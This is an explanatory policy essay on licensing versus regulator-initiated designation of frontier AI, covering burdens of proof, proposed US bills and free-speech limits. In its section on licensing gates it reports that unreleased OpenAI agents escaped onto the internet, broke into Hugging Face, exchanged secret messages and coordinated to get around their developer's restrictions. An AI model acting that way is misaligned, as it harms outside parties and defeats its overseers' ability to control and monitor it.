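# Pre-Market Licensing versus Regulator-Initiated Designation for Advanced AI Systems

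## Two ways to assign the burden of proof

A law that forbids dangerous AI systems draws a danger line, a threshold of capability, risk or computing power beyond which nobody may train, use or release a system. The law must also settle who has to prove which side of the line a given system is on. Licensing puts this burden on the developer, who may not proceed until an authority accepts its showing that the system is below the line. Under regulator-initiated designation, the burden is on the authority, and the developer may proceed until the authority finds that the system is over the line and, if the developer challenges the finding, proves it. Regulators in other fields use both procedures. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must approve a new medicine before anyone sells it, but it mostly inspects foods rather than clearing them in advance, as the political scientist Carpenter (2024)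 notes in *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence*.

A hypothetical law forbids the release of any AI model that can build a better successor without human help. A developer has a frontier model, meaning a general-purpose model at or near the limit of current capability. The developer's staff run a capability evaluation, which tests whether a model can do a specified dangerous thing, and the model stalls halfway through the research project they set it. An outside team gives the model more time and better tools, and it finishes most of the project. A government team gets mixed results. The evaluators' estimates of the probability that the model has the prohibited capability range from 1% to 30%, and as a group they settle on around 10%.

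Suppose that the licensing statute requires the authority to be more than 95% sure that a model is below the line. If the authority is only 90% sure, the model can't be released yet. Under designation, the authority must instead show that the model is more likely than not over the line. With the same test results, interpreted the same way, it can show only a 10% chance of that, so the developer can release the model.

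Let *p* be the probability that a model is dangerous. A licensing authority that must be more than *L* sure of safety licenses the model only if 1 − *p* is greater than *L*. A designating authority that must be more than *D* sure of danger stops the model only if *p* is greater than *D*. The regimes therefore reach opposite results for every *p* from 1 − *L* to *D*. In the example, *L* is 95% and *D* is 50%, so they disagree from 5% to 50%. If both statutes required only that a finding be more likely than not, the regimes would disagree only when *p* is exactly 50%, and the 10% model would get its license. So putting the burden on developers changes few final decisions unless the standard of proof is also demanding. Developers would still have to wait for a decision before releasing a model that needs a license.

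### What the burden terms mean

*Schaffer v. Weast* (O'Connor, 2005), a US Supreme Court opinion, quotes an evidence treatise that ranks "burden of proof" among the "slipperiest" legal terms. The case is a good guide to what the term covers. The parents of Brian Schaffer, a Maryland boy with learning disabilities, thought the county's plan for his schooling was inadequate, so they enrolled him in a private school and asked for a hearing to recover the cost. The hearing judge found the evidence close, put the burden on the parents and ruled for the school district. After a federal court held that the burden belonged to the district, the same judge reconsidered the case, found the evidence evenly balanced and ruled for the parents. The Supreme Court returned the burden to the parents because they were the party seeking relief.

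In that case, the burden of persuasion moved back and forth. This is the duty to convince the decision-maker, and the party that bears it loses if the evidence is inconclusive. New York Courts' *What is burden of proof?* reproduces a dictionary definition that extends this to cases where the answer is "simply too difficult to find", as it is in many disputes about what an AI model can do. If the evaluators of the 10% model had refused to give any probability, the burden of persuasion alone would have decided the outcome.

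The burden of production, the duty to bring forward evidence on a question, can fall on a different party from the burden of persuasion. In some US jurisdictions, according to the textbook summary *§ 4.05 Key Points*, a defendant who claims self-defense must produce some evidence of it, and the prosecution must then persuade the jury that the claim is false. Some scholars use "burden of proof" for production only. *Burdens of Proof in Civil Litigation* treats the rule as a way to divide the work of presenting evidence, because a court cannot look for facts itself and must rely on what the parties bring. An AI regulator, unlike a court, can investigate with its own testers. For a frontier model, the burden of production is largely a question of who runs the evaluations and who pays for them.

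The standard of proof is how strong the evidence must be for the party bearing the burden to win. A criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, while an ordinary civil claim requires only a preponderance of the evidence, meaning the claim is more likely true than not. One jury can therefore acquit a driver of manslaughter while another makes the same driver pay damages for the same crash.

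The default outcome is what the developer may do until there is a decision. In the Schaffer dispute, the default came from a "stay-put" provision in the federal statute, which keeps a child in the current school placement during the hearing. O'Connor pointed out that Congress could have given the child the placement the parents wanted during the dispute, but had not.

Either regime will make mistakes. It may clear a system that is over the danger line (a false clearance) or stop one that is below it (a false stop). Suppose an authority reviews a hundred models like the hypothetical one and the 10% estimate is accurate. Clearing them all would produce about ten false clearances, and stopping them all would produce about ninety false stops. Stopping them all may still be better if each false clearance does enough harm. That depends on whether 10% is above the break-even probability, the chance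 of being over the line at which stopping and allowing a system do equal expected harm.

### Four choices inside one phrase

A proposal to put "the burden" on developers or on regulators bundles four choices:

- who starts the proceeding;
- who supplies the evidence;
- who loses if the evidence settles nothing;
- what the developer may do in the meantime.

Legislators can set each of these independently of the others and of the standard of proof, which determines how much proof is needed rather than which party must provide it.

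Unless a statute provides otherwise, the party that must open the case usually also bears the burden of persuasion. Justice O'Connor's opinion in *Director, Office of Workers' Compensation Programs v. Greenwich Collieries* began from the ordinary rule that whoever seeks a change bears that burden, and noted that Congress had applied the same rule to federal administrative proceedings. A US statute that makes developers apply for permission will therefore usually place the burden on them, even if it doesn't say so, while one that makes the agency open the case will place it on the agency. Agencies have limited room to change this themselves. The Department of Labor once had a "true doubt" rule for benefit claims, such as those of miners with black lung disease, under which the claimant won when the evidence was evenly balanced. *Greenwich Collieries* struck that rule down.

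The duty to supply evidence is easier to separate from the burden of persuasion. The Schaffers' best argument was that fairness does not require people to prove facts that only their opponent knows, and a school district knows far more than parents do about its own program. O'Connor answered that federal law already gave parents the school's records and an independent evaluation at public expense, so the burden of persuasion could stay on them. AI legislators can likewise require the regulator to prove its case and the developer to share its records. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill before the U.S. Senate, would require developers to join a federal evaluation program and hand over materials on request. Whether sharing information is enough is less clear for frontier models than it was for schools. An outside expert can read a child's file in an afternoon, but perhaps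 only a few of the developer's engineers know how to get a model to perform at its best.

The default outcome can also be set independently of the rest, so even a licensing law can favor the developer when officials do not respond. The New York State Assembly's *Advanced Artificial Intelligence Licensing Act* (2025), a bill that has not become law, would bar anyone from operating a high-risk AI system without a license. Yet if a licensee asks to upgrade the system and the secretary of state neither answers nor extends the deadline within thirty business days, the upgrade counts as approved. The same bill would let the secretary order the makers of an unregistered system to halt development and public access before a hearing on whether the system is high-risk.

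The table shows how four common designs handle each of the four choices. A rebuttable presumption treats a system as over the legal threshold once the agency shows an easily measured fact, such as the amount of computing power used in training, unless the developer proves that the system is below the threshold.

| Design | Who starts | Who supplies the evidence | Who loses if the evidence settles nothing | What the developer may do in the meantime |
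|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure licensing | Developer, by applying | Developer | Developer | Wait |
| Presumption with rebuttal | Agency or developer, once the system meets the trigger | Agency on the trigger, developer on the rest | Developer, once the agency has shown the trigger | Usually wait, until the rebuttal succeeds |
| Agency order | Agency | Agency, often with material it can demand from the developer | Agency | Proceed until the order arrives, then stop, usually even while contesting it |
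| Court injunction | Agency, by suing | Agency, often with material the court makes the developer disclose | Agency | Proceed until a judge orders a halt |

The agency order and the court injunction differ only in who can stop the developer and when, but that difference can matter more than the burden of persuasion. An official who takes the outside team's result on the 10% model seriously and has the power to issue orders could halt the release today and defend the decision next month. Without that power, the official has to convince a judge while the model is already in use.

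### Licensing a system, a company or an auditor

Licensing relies on the "permit power", which Biber and Ruhl (2014) describe in *The Permit Power Revisited* as a statutory prohibition on an activity combined with an agency's discretion to authorize it. Two decades earlier, the law professor Richard Epstein had attacked this arrangement as "a complete inversion of the proper distribution of power". Biber and Ruhl grant that the power is vast and open to abuse, but they think Epstein caricatured it. Agencies can also issue general permits, which authorize a whole category of activity on standard terms and so remove much of the case-by-case discretion that worried Epstein. An AI agency could likewise clear an entire class of modest models at once and review individually only the few near the threshold.

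The permission discussed so far is for a thing or an activity. Current AI bills also use "license" for permission granted to companies and to auditors, but only the licensing of AI systems puts the burden described above on developers.

Medicines are the clearest case of licensing a product. According to Carpenter, the regulated unit is the molecule even more than the firm. The firm must run experiments on the molecule, and the regulator uses the data to decide whether the firm may sell it. Even a firm with a spotless record must provide this evidence for each new drug.

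The New York State Assembly bill mixes licensing of the product with licensing of the company. It would require a licensed company to get a supplemental license for each further high-risk system it develops, but the ground on which the secretary may refuse an application is the ethics, experience, "character and general fitness" of the applicant and its associates. States license lenders and private detectives in the same way. An honest and competent company could pass such a test even if its model were far too dangerous.

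The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would have the Commerce Department license auditors, called "independent verification organizations," to assess the largest developers. Applicants for this license would have to demonstrate their independence from the AI industry. Developers would not need a license for their models. To stop a model, the Secretary of Commerce would have to issue an emergency order and justify it at a hearing if the developer requested one, so the bill is a form of designation for models.

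### Why the choice weighs more in a ban

The burden of persuasion makes little difference in most disputes. O'Connor observed that very few school cases end in a tie, and a rule based on a measurable quantity, such as the number of operations used in training, leaves even less to argue about. A ban on superintelligence, or on recursive self-improvement (AI that builds better AI), would leave many more cases unsettled.

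Part of the difficulty is defining which systems are forbidden. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of a bill before Congress, defines them as systems with capabilities that "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that somebody could easily modify to have such capabilities. The summary does not specify how many tasks make the range broad, and testing a system as it stands does not reveal everything that an easy modification would bring out. A ban on recursive self-improvement poses a similar problem, because it must specify how much of the research an AI has to do before it counts as the builder.

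Evidence about the risks of frontier AI is also thin. Drug regulators generally know which harms to look for. Carpenter's example is liver damage, for which they have established measurements and statistics. People cannot yet confidently list the possible harms of frontier AI, let alone estimate their probabilities. If no available evidence can meet the burden of proof, whoever bears it loses every case, so licensing bans all the systems it covers and designation permits them all. Anyone who asks developers to prove safety to a very high standard today may in effect be asking for a moratorium, and should be ready to defend one.

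Criminal penalties still leave the burden of proof on the government. Sanders and Casar propose prison terms of up to twenty years, but a prosecutor would have to prove the violation beyond reasonable doubt, presumably after someone had built the system. Their proposed pause does more to change the default, because advanced AI development would stop until a new agency had rules and a review process in place.

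Mistakes may also be permanent. Carpenter considers FDA approvals reversible in practice because the agency can pull a drug from the market, but nobody can recall a model once enough people hold copies of its weights, the numerical parameters that make it work. If the developer of the 10% model publishes its weights and the outside team turns out to have been right, a designation six months later will not retrieve the copies. Wrongly stopping a model is easier to undo, since the authority can lift the stop when better evidence arrives, although a developer that loses a year to a competitor cannot recover that time.

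## How a developer would obtain a licence for an AI system

Most proposals to license AI systems are modelled on the approval of medicines. Carpenter notes that calls for an "FDA for algorithms" go back at least to 2017. In May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI work above a certain level of capability. At the same hearing, the psychologist Gary Marcus asked for an "FDA-like regulatory regime" that would weigh the risks and benefits of large deployments. Libertarian writers attacked the idea almost immediately.

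Two months later, Anderljung and colleagues published *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), which said a government would need ways to write and update safety standards, see what developers were doing, and make them comply. They considered licensing as one way to enforce compliance. *Certified Safe* (2024) then set out a detailed procedure, based mainly on how the Federal Aviation Administration certifies new types of aircraft.

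Carpenter complained that people were using the FDA as a vague metaphor. He defines "approval regulation" as a regime in which the regulator makes a firm experiment on a new product before selling it, then uses the data to decide whether the firm may sell all of it, part of it or none. Many governments require a fee or a form before a business opens, which keeps some people out but produces no knowledge about the product. By Carpenter's definition, the New York State Assembly's bill, with its character test, creates a licence but hardly approval regulation. He writes that the main cost in drug approval is the experiments that come before the agency's decision.

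### Applying before training begins

If the developer of the 10% model had needed a licence under *Certified Safe*, its duties would have begun when it planned a training run that would use more than a set amount of computing power. A developer can tell in advance whether it has to apply, because it knows how much computing power it will use long before anyone knows what the model can do. *Certified Safe* specifies only "some large threshold", but a bill now in the Senate sets the threshold at 10^26 operations. Thirty thousand chips, each performing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, would take a little over three months to do that much.

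The developer would first apply for a "Training Authorization". The application would describe the model, give a timetable for training and estimate how the model's capabilities will grow during training. The regulator would also verify that agreed safety and security measures are in place. Because there would be no model to test yet, the regulator could judge only the developer's forecasts and precautions.

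The forecasts become useful once training starts. *Certified Safe* recommends estimating capabilities at checkpoints, the intermediate versions that a developer saves during a run, to learn how predictable and manageable the training is. Suppose the developer had forecast that its model would finish a tenth of the research project by the midpoint of training, and the midpoint version finished a third. This would show that the developer understood its model less well than it had told the regulator, which is a good reason to slow down, even though it would not prove that the model was over the danger line.

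### Testing, decision and conditions

While the model trains, the regulator and the developer write a "Certification Basis", the list of requirements that the model must meet before anyone may deploy it. The regulator specifies each requirement, and the developer plans experiments to show that the model meets it. The experiments take place after training, and the developer gets permission to deploy only if verified results show that the model meets every requirement.

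A list of requirements lets the developer prove specific claims about the model, rather than prove that it is safe in everything it might do. For the 10% model, a requirement might be that it cannot complete the research project even with the best available tools and a week of computing time. The developer's tests suggest that the model would pass, and the outside team's tests suggest that it would fail. The developer bears the burden of persuasion, so it does not get the licence unless it can explain away the difference.

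*Certified Safe* counts writing this list of requirements among the major obstacles to the scheme, because they must all be specific, demonstrable and, together, comprehensive. Narrow requirements are easy to test but cover little, while a rule that the model must never help anybody cause a catastrophe would cover nearly everything, but no experiment could show that a model meets it. A model could also meet every requirement and still be dangerous in a way that nobody had thought to list.

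The developer could test its own AI system, as drug companies do when they run their own trials. The FDA follows the results of those trials on roughly the same schedule, though with less precision. *Certified Safe* likewise has the developer plan the tests. A government laboratory or government-licensed private firms could do the testing instead. The law must also say what happens if the licensing authority doesn't respond to an application. The US drug law of 1938 gave the FDA only 60 days to refuse a new drug.

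A developer whose application succeeds receives a deployment card, which sets out how it may lawfully deploy the model, and instructions for keeping the model safe afterwards. These continuing duties need their own enforcement. Carpenter cites a finding that five years after the FDA approved a group of new drugs in 2008, their makers had fulfilled only 31% of their commitments to run follow-up studies. Developers also keep changing their models after release, so the law would have to specify which changes require a new application. Requiring one for every small adjustment would overwhelm the regulator, but without any such requirement a developer could get a weak version licensed and then improve it.

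A developer that is refused a licence still has the model. Drugs that fail in trials are shelved, with little risk that anyone will seize them and put them to another use. Carpenter points out that little besides strong computer security prevents this with a failed AI model. Sanders and Casar would go further and have a federal agency supervise the destruction of systems that exceed the danger threshold they set.

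### Gates at training, internal use and release

A gate is a point at which the developer must stop and wait for permission. *Certified Safe* has one gate before training and another before deployment. A third could come between them, when the developer first uses a finished model inside the company.

| Gate | What the authority has to go on | What a refusal prevents | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
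| Before training | Forecasts, plans and results from earlier models | The existence of the model, and so its theft | The model turns out more capable than the forecast |
| Before internal use | Tests on the finished model | Use of the model in the company's own research and computer systems | Accidents during training or testing, and theft of the weights |
| Before release | More tests, plus experience from internal use | Public access, including misuse by customers | Anything that happens inside the company |

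A check at release comes too late to enforce a ban on recursive self-improvement. The hypothetical law in the previous section forbids only *release*, so a developer could obey it while keeping a prohibited model in-house and using it to build its successor.

Unreleased systems can also harm outsiders. In July 2026, unreleased OpenAI agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts other people's AI models and data. The press release *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, describes an OpenAI incident that became known that month, though it does not name Hugging Face. According to the release, more than 1,000 agents got onto the internet on their own, exchanged tens of thousands of secret messages and worked together to get around OpenAI's restrictions, and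 OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice.

A law that required a licence only for release would not have applied to those agents, since OpenAI had not asked to release them. A law that required one for internal use might have, but only if it defined "use" broadly enough to include research and testing. Under that definition, however, a developer would need a licence to run the very tests whose results it needed to obtain one. A sensible law would probably let developers test within an approved secure setting and require a licence for anything beyond it. Even then, the licence would offer little protection if the developer could not detect agents leaving that setting.

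The delay in noticing also matters for enforcement. *Certified Safe* lists unsanctioned deployment, including deployment inside the company, first among its challenges and recommends stronger protection for whistleblowers. It treats the problem as noncompliance by the firm, but the OpenAI incident shows that a firm may also break the terms of a licence without knowing it.

### What current proposals would make developers show

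The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), a bill from Senators Hawley and Blumenthal, would require developers to cooperate with testing but not to pass it. It would apply to systems above the threshold of 10^26 operations. The Department of Energy would run the testing program and could ask for code, training data and model weights. Nobody could deploy a covered system without cooperating, and a violation would cost at least $1 million a day. But the bill contains no pass mark and gives the Secretary of Energy no power to refuse a model, so a developer that handed over everything could release a model even if the program's report identified grave risks.

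In the terms of the previous section, the bill places a burden of production on developers but no burden of persuasion on anyone. It requires testing, as approval regulation does, but includes no veto. Its deployment ban applies only when a system leaves the developer's custody, so it does not restrict internal use, although the duty to participate in the program covers even companies that have only taken steps to start a training run. The program may be a first stage, because within 360 days the Secretary would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight that includes recommendations on licensing.

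OpenAI's June 2026 framework has a similar limit. An evaluator could inform people of a worrying result, but it could not block the model's release on its own.

*Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026), a memo for the think tank Third Way, centers on a veto. Vetting would be compulsory for frontier models, and a model that failed could not be released to the public. The memo is partly a response to the US government's use of an export control directive in June 2026 to suspend access to Anthropic's Fable 5, after another company found a way around the model's safeguards. The government later lifted the restrictions without explaining why. Sexton argues that officials already have a veto in practice, and that a statutory process would at least make them use it predictably.

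The deciding body could be CAISI, the Commerce Department body that tests frontier models, or private auditors licensed by the government. CAISI could use classified information more easily, but putting it in charge would give the White House influence over every release, and it is currently too small for the job. Private auditors would be further from politics, but developers would pay them, and Sexton worries that they could end up approving models without real scrutiny. He also criticizes the FRONTIER Act, which relies on such auditors, because it does not require anyone to approve or reject a model before release.

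Sexton never settles who bears the burden of persuasion, so a bill based on the memo would have to. In one place he writes that the evaluation must answer "Is this model safe to release?" In another he describes CAISI as a filter that catches models with unacceptably high risks and lets safer ones through. These standards may lead to opposite decisions about the 10% model. If evaluators must find a model safe before it can be released, they can't approve this one. If they only have to catch unsafe models, they may let it through because they haven't found it unsafe.

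The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act combines a prohibition with a licence. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would write safety rules under which companies would submit plans before development and obtain final approval before public deployment. A company would presumably bear the burden of persuasion under *Greenwich Collieries*, since it would be asking for the approval.

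The bill's prohibition covers superintelligence and any system with one of six "precursor" characteristics, which Del Schlangen examines in Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026). One characteristic is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Others include deceiving humans and helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy such a system, even internally, so the prohibition would apply during training as well as at release.

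Sanders and Casar's summary does not specify who must prove to the new department that a system is superintelligent or has a precursor trait, and the passages of the introduced bill that Schlangen quotes do not settle this either. In a criminal trial, the government would bear the burden of proof, though Schlangen notes that the penalties extend to reckless violations, so prosecutors would not always have to show intent.

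Who has the burden of proof would matter immediately. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, and that the use of AI in research caused most of the speedup. Schlangen thinks people could argue about whether that is "greatly" accelerating research. Anthropic could carry on during the argument if the department had to prove that it was, but would have to stop if the company had to prove that it was not. Schlangen's stronger point is that the sponsors say current models can automate AI research, which would put models already in use past the threshold regardless of who had the burden of proof.

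The second branch of the definition of superintelligence would be even harder to prove or disprove. Cappelletti (2026) reports in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that it includes any system with sufficient capabilities to plan and execute the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. Evaluators can test some of the abilities this would require, such as hacking or long-term planning, but they cannot test the full capability. A party required to prove that a system has or lacks it would therefore have to infer this from the narrower tests.

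Even some supporters of licensing oppose the bill. Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, still wants the AI agency he recommended to the Senate in 2023, and thinks a temporary pause, perhaps of several years, may be necessary. He objects to making the ban permanent and unilateral. Unlike licensing, a permanent ban gives developers no way to win permission when the evidence improves.

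### Whether AI meets the conditions for approval

Carpenter argues that approval regulation works for medicines because the regulator can identify the product, the firm that makes it and the harms to look for. The regulator can also observe that a product is under development, that the required experiments are taking place and what their results are.

Unlike a drug, whose molecule stays the same, an AI model has variants. Developers and customers can create them cheaply through low-rank adaptation, which trains a small set of additional numbers and leaves the original weights unchanged. A regulator that counts each variant as a new product will have too many to examine and will miss dangerous ones, but if it counts only a few, dangerous variants will escape review. Recursive self-improvement would make this problem much worse, since a licensed model might itself produce the next products.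 Differences between models also weaken the statistical evidence from testing, whereas a drug trial can pool thousands of patients because they all took the same drug.

Carpenter considers the reply that testing an AI model is more like a bank stress test than a drug trial, because examiners search for the conditions that make it fail. Such a test would not need thousands of identical cases. But he knows of no financial regulator that requires a stress test before a product is released, so someone would have to work out how to use the results to approve or reject a model. He suggests starting with standardized evaluations.

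The firms are easier to identify, at least at the frontier. *Certified Safe* expects only a small pool of models to need review, because reaching dangerous capabilities takes large investments. Carpenter thinks approval may work best in an industry with few producers. He is less confident about companies that adapt and deploy other people's models, because there could be very many of them, and about whether training will stay expensive. A licence tied to computing power covers the largest developers well, but it becomes less effective if later methods produce the same capabilities with less computing power.

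The condition about harms is the hardest to meet, and Carpenter gives a mathematical reason. Ordinary statistics assumes that one can divide the possible bad outcomes into separate events and add up their probabilities:

P(A₁ or A₂ or A₃ …) = P(A₁) + P(A₂) + P(A₃) + …

If evaluators put the chance of one catastrophe at 1% and of two others at 0.5% each, and no two can happen together, the chance that one of the three happens is 2%. For a frontier model, this total is only a minimum because it leaves out catastrophes that nobody has thought of, whereas a similar total for a medicine may be close to the whole risk.

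Even a complete list would not be enough without some idea of the costs. Carpenter uses a simple insurance model in which the total harm over a period is the sum of the costs of the incidents, X = Y₁ + Y₂ + … + Y_N, where N is the number of incidents and each Y is the cost of one. Suppose that AI systems cause four serious incidents a year, at $10 million each. The expected cost is $40 million a year. If one incident in a thousand would instead cost $1 trillion, the expected cost rises to about $4 billion a year, but an incident of that size would occur only once in 250 years on average. A regulator with a few years of records could not tell the two situations apart.

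Carpenter's remedy is "speculative pathology", in which people and AI models would invent and study harms that have not happened yet, much as military planners play war games. He also cautions, in a point that applies to any licensing authority, that being able to imagine a scenario in which the world ends does not by itself justify the most restrictive response.

It is also difficult to observe what a developer is doing. Outsiders may be able to detect large training runs because they use so much hardware and electricity, and rival developers may watch each other, but it is much harder to see what a model does inside the company. Carpenter's account of drug approval assumes that the firm at least observes its own experiments. OpenAI's delay in discovering what its agents had done suggests that an AI developer may not always do so.

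Carpenter suggests that governments could begin with registration and reporting, and learn from the results, rather than drop the idea. For example, the number of unregistered models discovered would give a minimum estimate of how many developers were evading the rules. Governments could also use a surrogate endpoint, an early measurement that stands in for the outcome people care about, as tumor growth stands in for survival in cancer trials. For AI, this might be how easily an attacker can defeat a model's safeguards.

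Carpenter also expects AI rules to be easier to reverse than drug rules. Drug agencies, companies and professions have built close ties over decades, but such ties barely exist in AI, so a legislature could try a licence for the largest models and repeal it if it worked badly. This is a good argument for experimenting early, before those ties form. It is a weaker argument that waiting is safe, because Carpenter accepts that the worst events could leave conditions that are hard to escape. For the very largest training runs, his conditions about products and firms seem close enough to being met for a trial, but his condition about harms does not. A licence issued under those circumstances would show that a model had passed certain tests, not that it was safe.

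### Free-speech limits on licensing in the United States

The FDA can require approval before a company sells a drug without much concern for the First Amendment, because selling a drug isn't speech. If releasing an AI model counts as speech, requiring a licence to release it may be a prior restraint, a government order that prevents expression before it takes place. US courts presume that prior restraints are unconstitutional unless the government can justify them.

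*Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) set the rules for licensing speech. Maryland required cinemas to submit every film to a board of censors. Ronald Freedman showed a film in Baltimore without submitting it, and the state convicted him even though it conceded that the board would have licensed the film. The Supreme Court reversed the conviction because the procedure gave speech too little protection. It held that a censor must bear the burden of proving that a film is unprotected. The censor must either issue a licence or go to court within a short, fixed time, and the court must decide promptly.

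Under those rules, the developer of an AI model would still have to submit it and wait briefly. To block its release, the government would then have to start a case and persuade a judge, and the developer would win if the evidence was inconclusive. So the 10% model would be released unless the government persuaded the judge to accept a standard of proof much lower than more likely than not. A statute could therefore be called a licensing law but operate much like designation with a waiting period.

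*Freedman* does not apply to every permit that affects speech. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Supreme Court refused to extend *Freedman*'s procedural requirements to permits for large events in public parks, because the city was not judging what people planned to say. A government could argue that an AI licence is similar because the authority would assess whether a model can design a pathogen or build its own successor, not which opinions it expresses. This argument would be weaker if the authority refused a licence because of the content of the model's answers to users.

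A First Amendment claim requires a court to find that there is speech to protect. Computer code has some protection. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment covers source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. A year later, in *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, another appeals court agreed but still upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did rather than what it expressed. Model weights fit the reasoning of *Junger* less well, because nobody writes them by hand and hardly anyone can read ideas in them. A developer would point out, however, that researchers publish and study them.

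Whether a model's outputs count as speech is just as uncertain. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, in a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, declined at that stage to hold that a chatbot's words were speech. Other judges may disagree, particularly where users claim a right to receive the words.

The three gates are unlikely to survive a legal challenge equally well. Training a model and using it internally look more like conduct than publication, and the government can require licences for many kinds of dangerous conduct. Posting model weights for anyone to download looks the most like publishing, and it is also the kind of release where a regulator's mistake would matter most.

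## How a regulator would restrict an AI system on its own initiative

Under regulator-initiated designation, a developer can train, use and release a model without first getting permission. How well this protects the public depends on how soon an authority can step in and how much it has to prove. Congress has not yet passed a law that settles either question for frontier models. The most detailed proposal is section 8 of the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), a U.S. House bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026. It would let the Secretary of Commerce halt a model before proving the case for doing so. A rival draft, which the AI developer Anthropic circulated that autumn, would require the Commerce Department to persuade a judge first. In June 2026, the government cut off access to two of Anthropic's models, although no statute defined how dangerous an AI model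 had to be before officials could do so.

### What the Secretary would have to find

Section 8 covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The Secretary could suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of such a model after finding that it presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The FRONTIER Act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that the model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of the following in that incident:

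- give help that is not publicly available in developing or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

Under the single-incident rule, if a model helped criminals carry out forty separate cyberattacks that each caused $100 million in damage, none would meet the threshold, even though the damage would total $4 billion. A stock market crash would not count either, because the bill's definition of property excludes losses in the value of shares.

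The Secretary has to prove a risk, which is easier than proving that a model is dangerous. The hypothetical designation statute failed to stop the 10% model because the authority had to show that the model was more likely than not over the danger line. The FRONTIER Act defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending", so a 10% chance of disaster might itself be the material risk that the Secretary needs to find. A developer would argue for a narrower reading, that "imminent" means the harm is close. The bill doesn't specify how probable a disaster must be for the risk to be material, so the Secretary would be the first to decide.

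Evaluators suspect that the 10% model can build a better successor without human help, but this ability is not on the bill's list. So the Secretary would have to argue that the model or its successor might escape human control and cause harm on the required scale. That adds a second uncertain step to the case, and the capability evaluations provide little evidence about it.

### From an auditor's warning to a final order

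The FRONTIER Act would require developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the previous three years to retain an auditor licensed under the Act. An auditor that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer the model to the Secretary within 72 hours, but only if the model also failed the bill's general standard for auditors, under which a model is acceptable when its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. An auditor that saw a serious and immediate risk but thought the benefits were larger would therefore have no duty to refer the model. The Secretary could still act without a referral.

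The Secretary would start with a provisional order, which requires only a "preliminary determination" that the risk exists, and not yet the full finding or a technical assessment. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem and be heard before the order. If the Secretary decides that the danger is too imminent for that, the Secretary can issue the order without warning, together with a written explanation.

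A provisional order takes effect as soon as the developer receives it. Each day of violation could cost $10 million, and anyone who willfully violates the order could go to prison for up to ten years. The Secretary might restrict only certain users or purposes, or just require a particular safeguard. By default, the order also covers modified versions of the model and later models trained in substantial part on the model's outputs, so the developer could not avoid it by fine-tuning and renaming the model.

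The table follows a restriction in which everyone uses all the time the bill allows, counting from the day the developer receives the order.

| Day | What happens | What the Secretary needs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The provisional order takes effect | A preliminary determination |
| 10 | The developer's time to ask for a hearing runs out | Nothing further |
| 40 | The Secretary must decide the outcome of the hearing | "Adequate evidence" for the order |
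| 45 | The provisional order lapses unless a final order has replaced it | A written finding, with its factual basis and reasons |
| 135 | The final order lapses unless the Secretary has renewed it | A new finding, based on the facts at that time |

A developer that asked for a hearing on the first day would have a decision by day 30, and the provisional order would lapse a week later if the Secretary had not issued a final one. The Secretary could not restart the 45 days by issuing a second provisional order on the same facts. A final order lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it any number of times, for up to 90 days each, but each renewal requires a new finding. Keeping a model off the market for a year would require the original finding and three more.

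These expiry dates keep the burden of persuasion on the regulator. If an order lasted until the developer proved the model safe, a temporary stop would become a licensing regime for that model. Because the order expires, the developer may resume unless an official can renew the finding.

A developer can apply to have an order lifted at any time, without waiting for renewal, and every order must state the conditions for lifting it. The Secretary must answer within 14 days. The bill does not specify who bears the burden of persuasion on such an application, but under the ordinary rule from *Greenwich Collieries* it would probably fall on the developer, as the party asking for a change. After one refusal, the Secretary may summarily reject another application that offers no substantially new facts.

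### Who tests the Secretary's evidence

The hearing is the first time anyone tests the government's case. The Secretary must give the developer all the information behind the order and has the burden of showing that "adequate evidence" supports it. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office describes this burden more loosely, as "justifying the order". Neither document explains how much evidence is adequate.

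In federal purchasing, an agency may suspend a contractor on "adequate evidence" of misconduct, which the Federal Acquisition Regulation defines as information sufficient to support a reasonable belief. If courts read the phrase the same way in the FRONTIER Act, the standard of proof would be well below "more likely than not." The outside team's result on the 10% model might well support a reasonable belief that the model can build its successor, but it would give less support to the belief that more than 50 people could be killed or hurt.

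The Secretary also chooses the hearing officer and makes the final determination. The government bears the burden of persuasion, but it must persuade the same official who issued the order. US agencies often combine these roles. The developer would see the evidence and respond on the record, but it could not expect a neutral decision.

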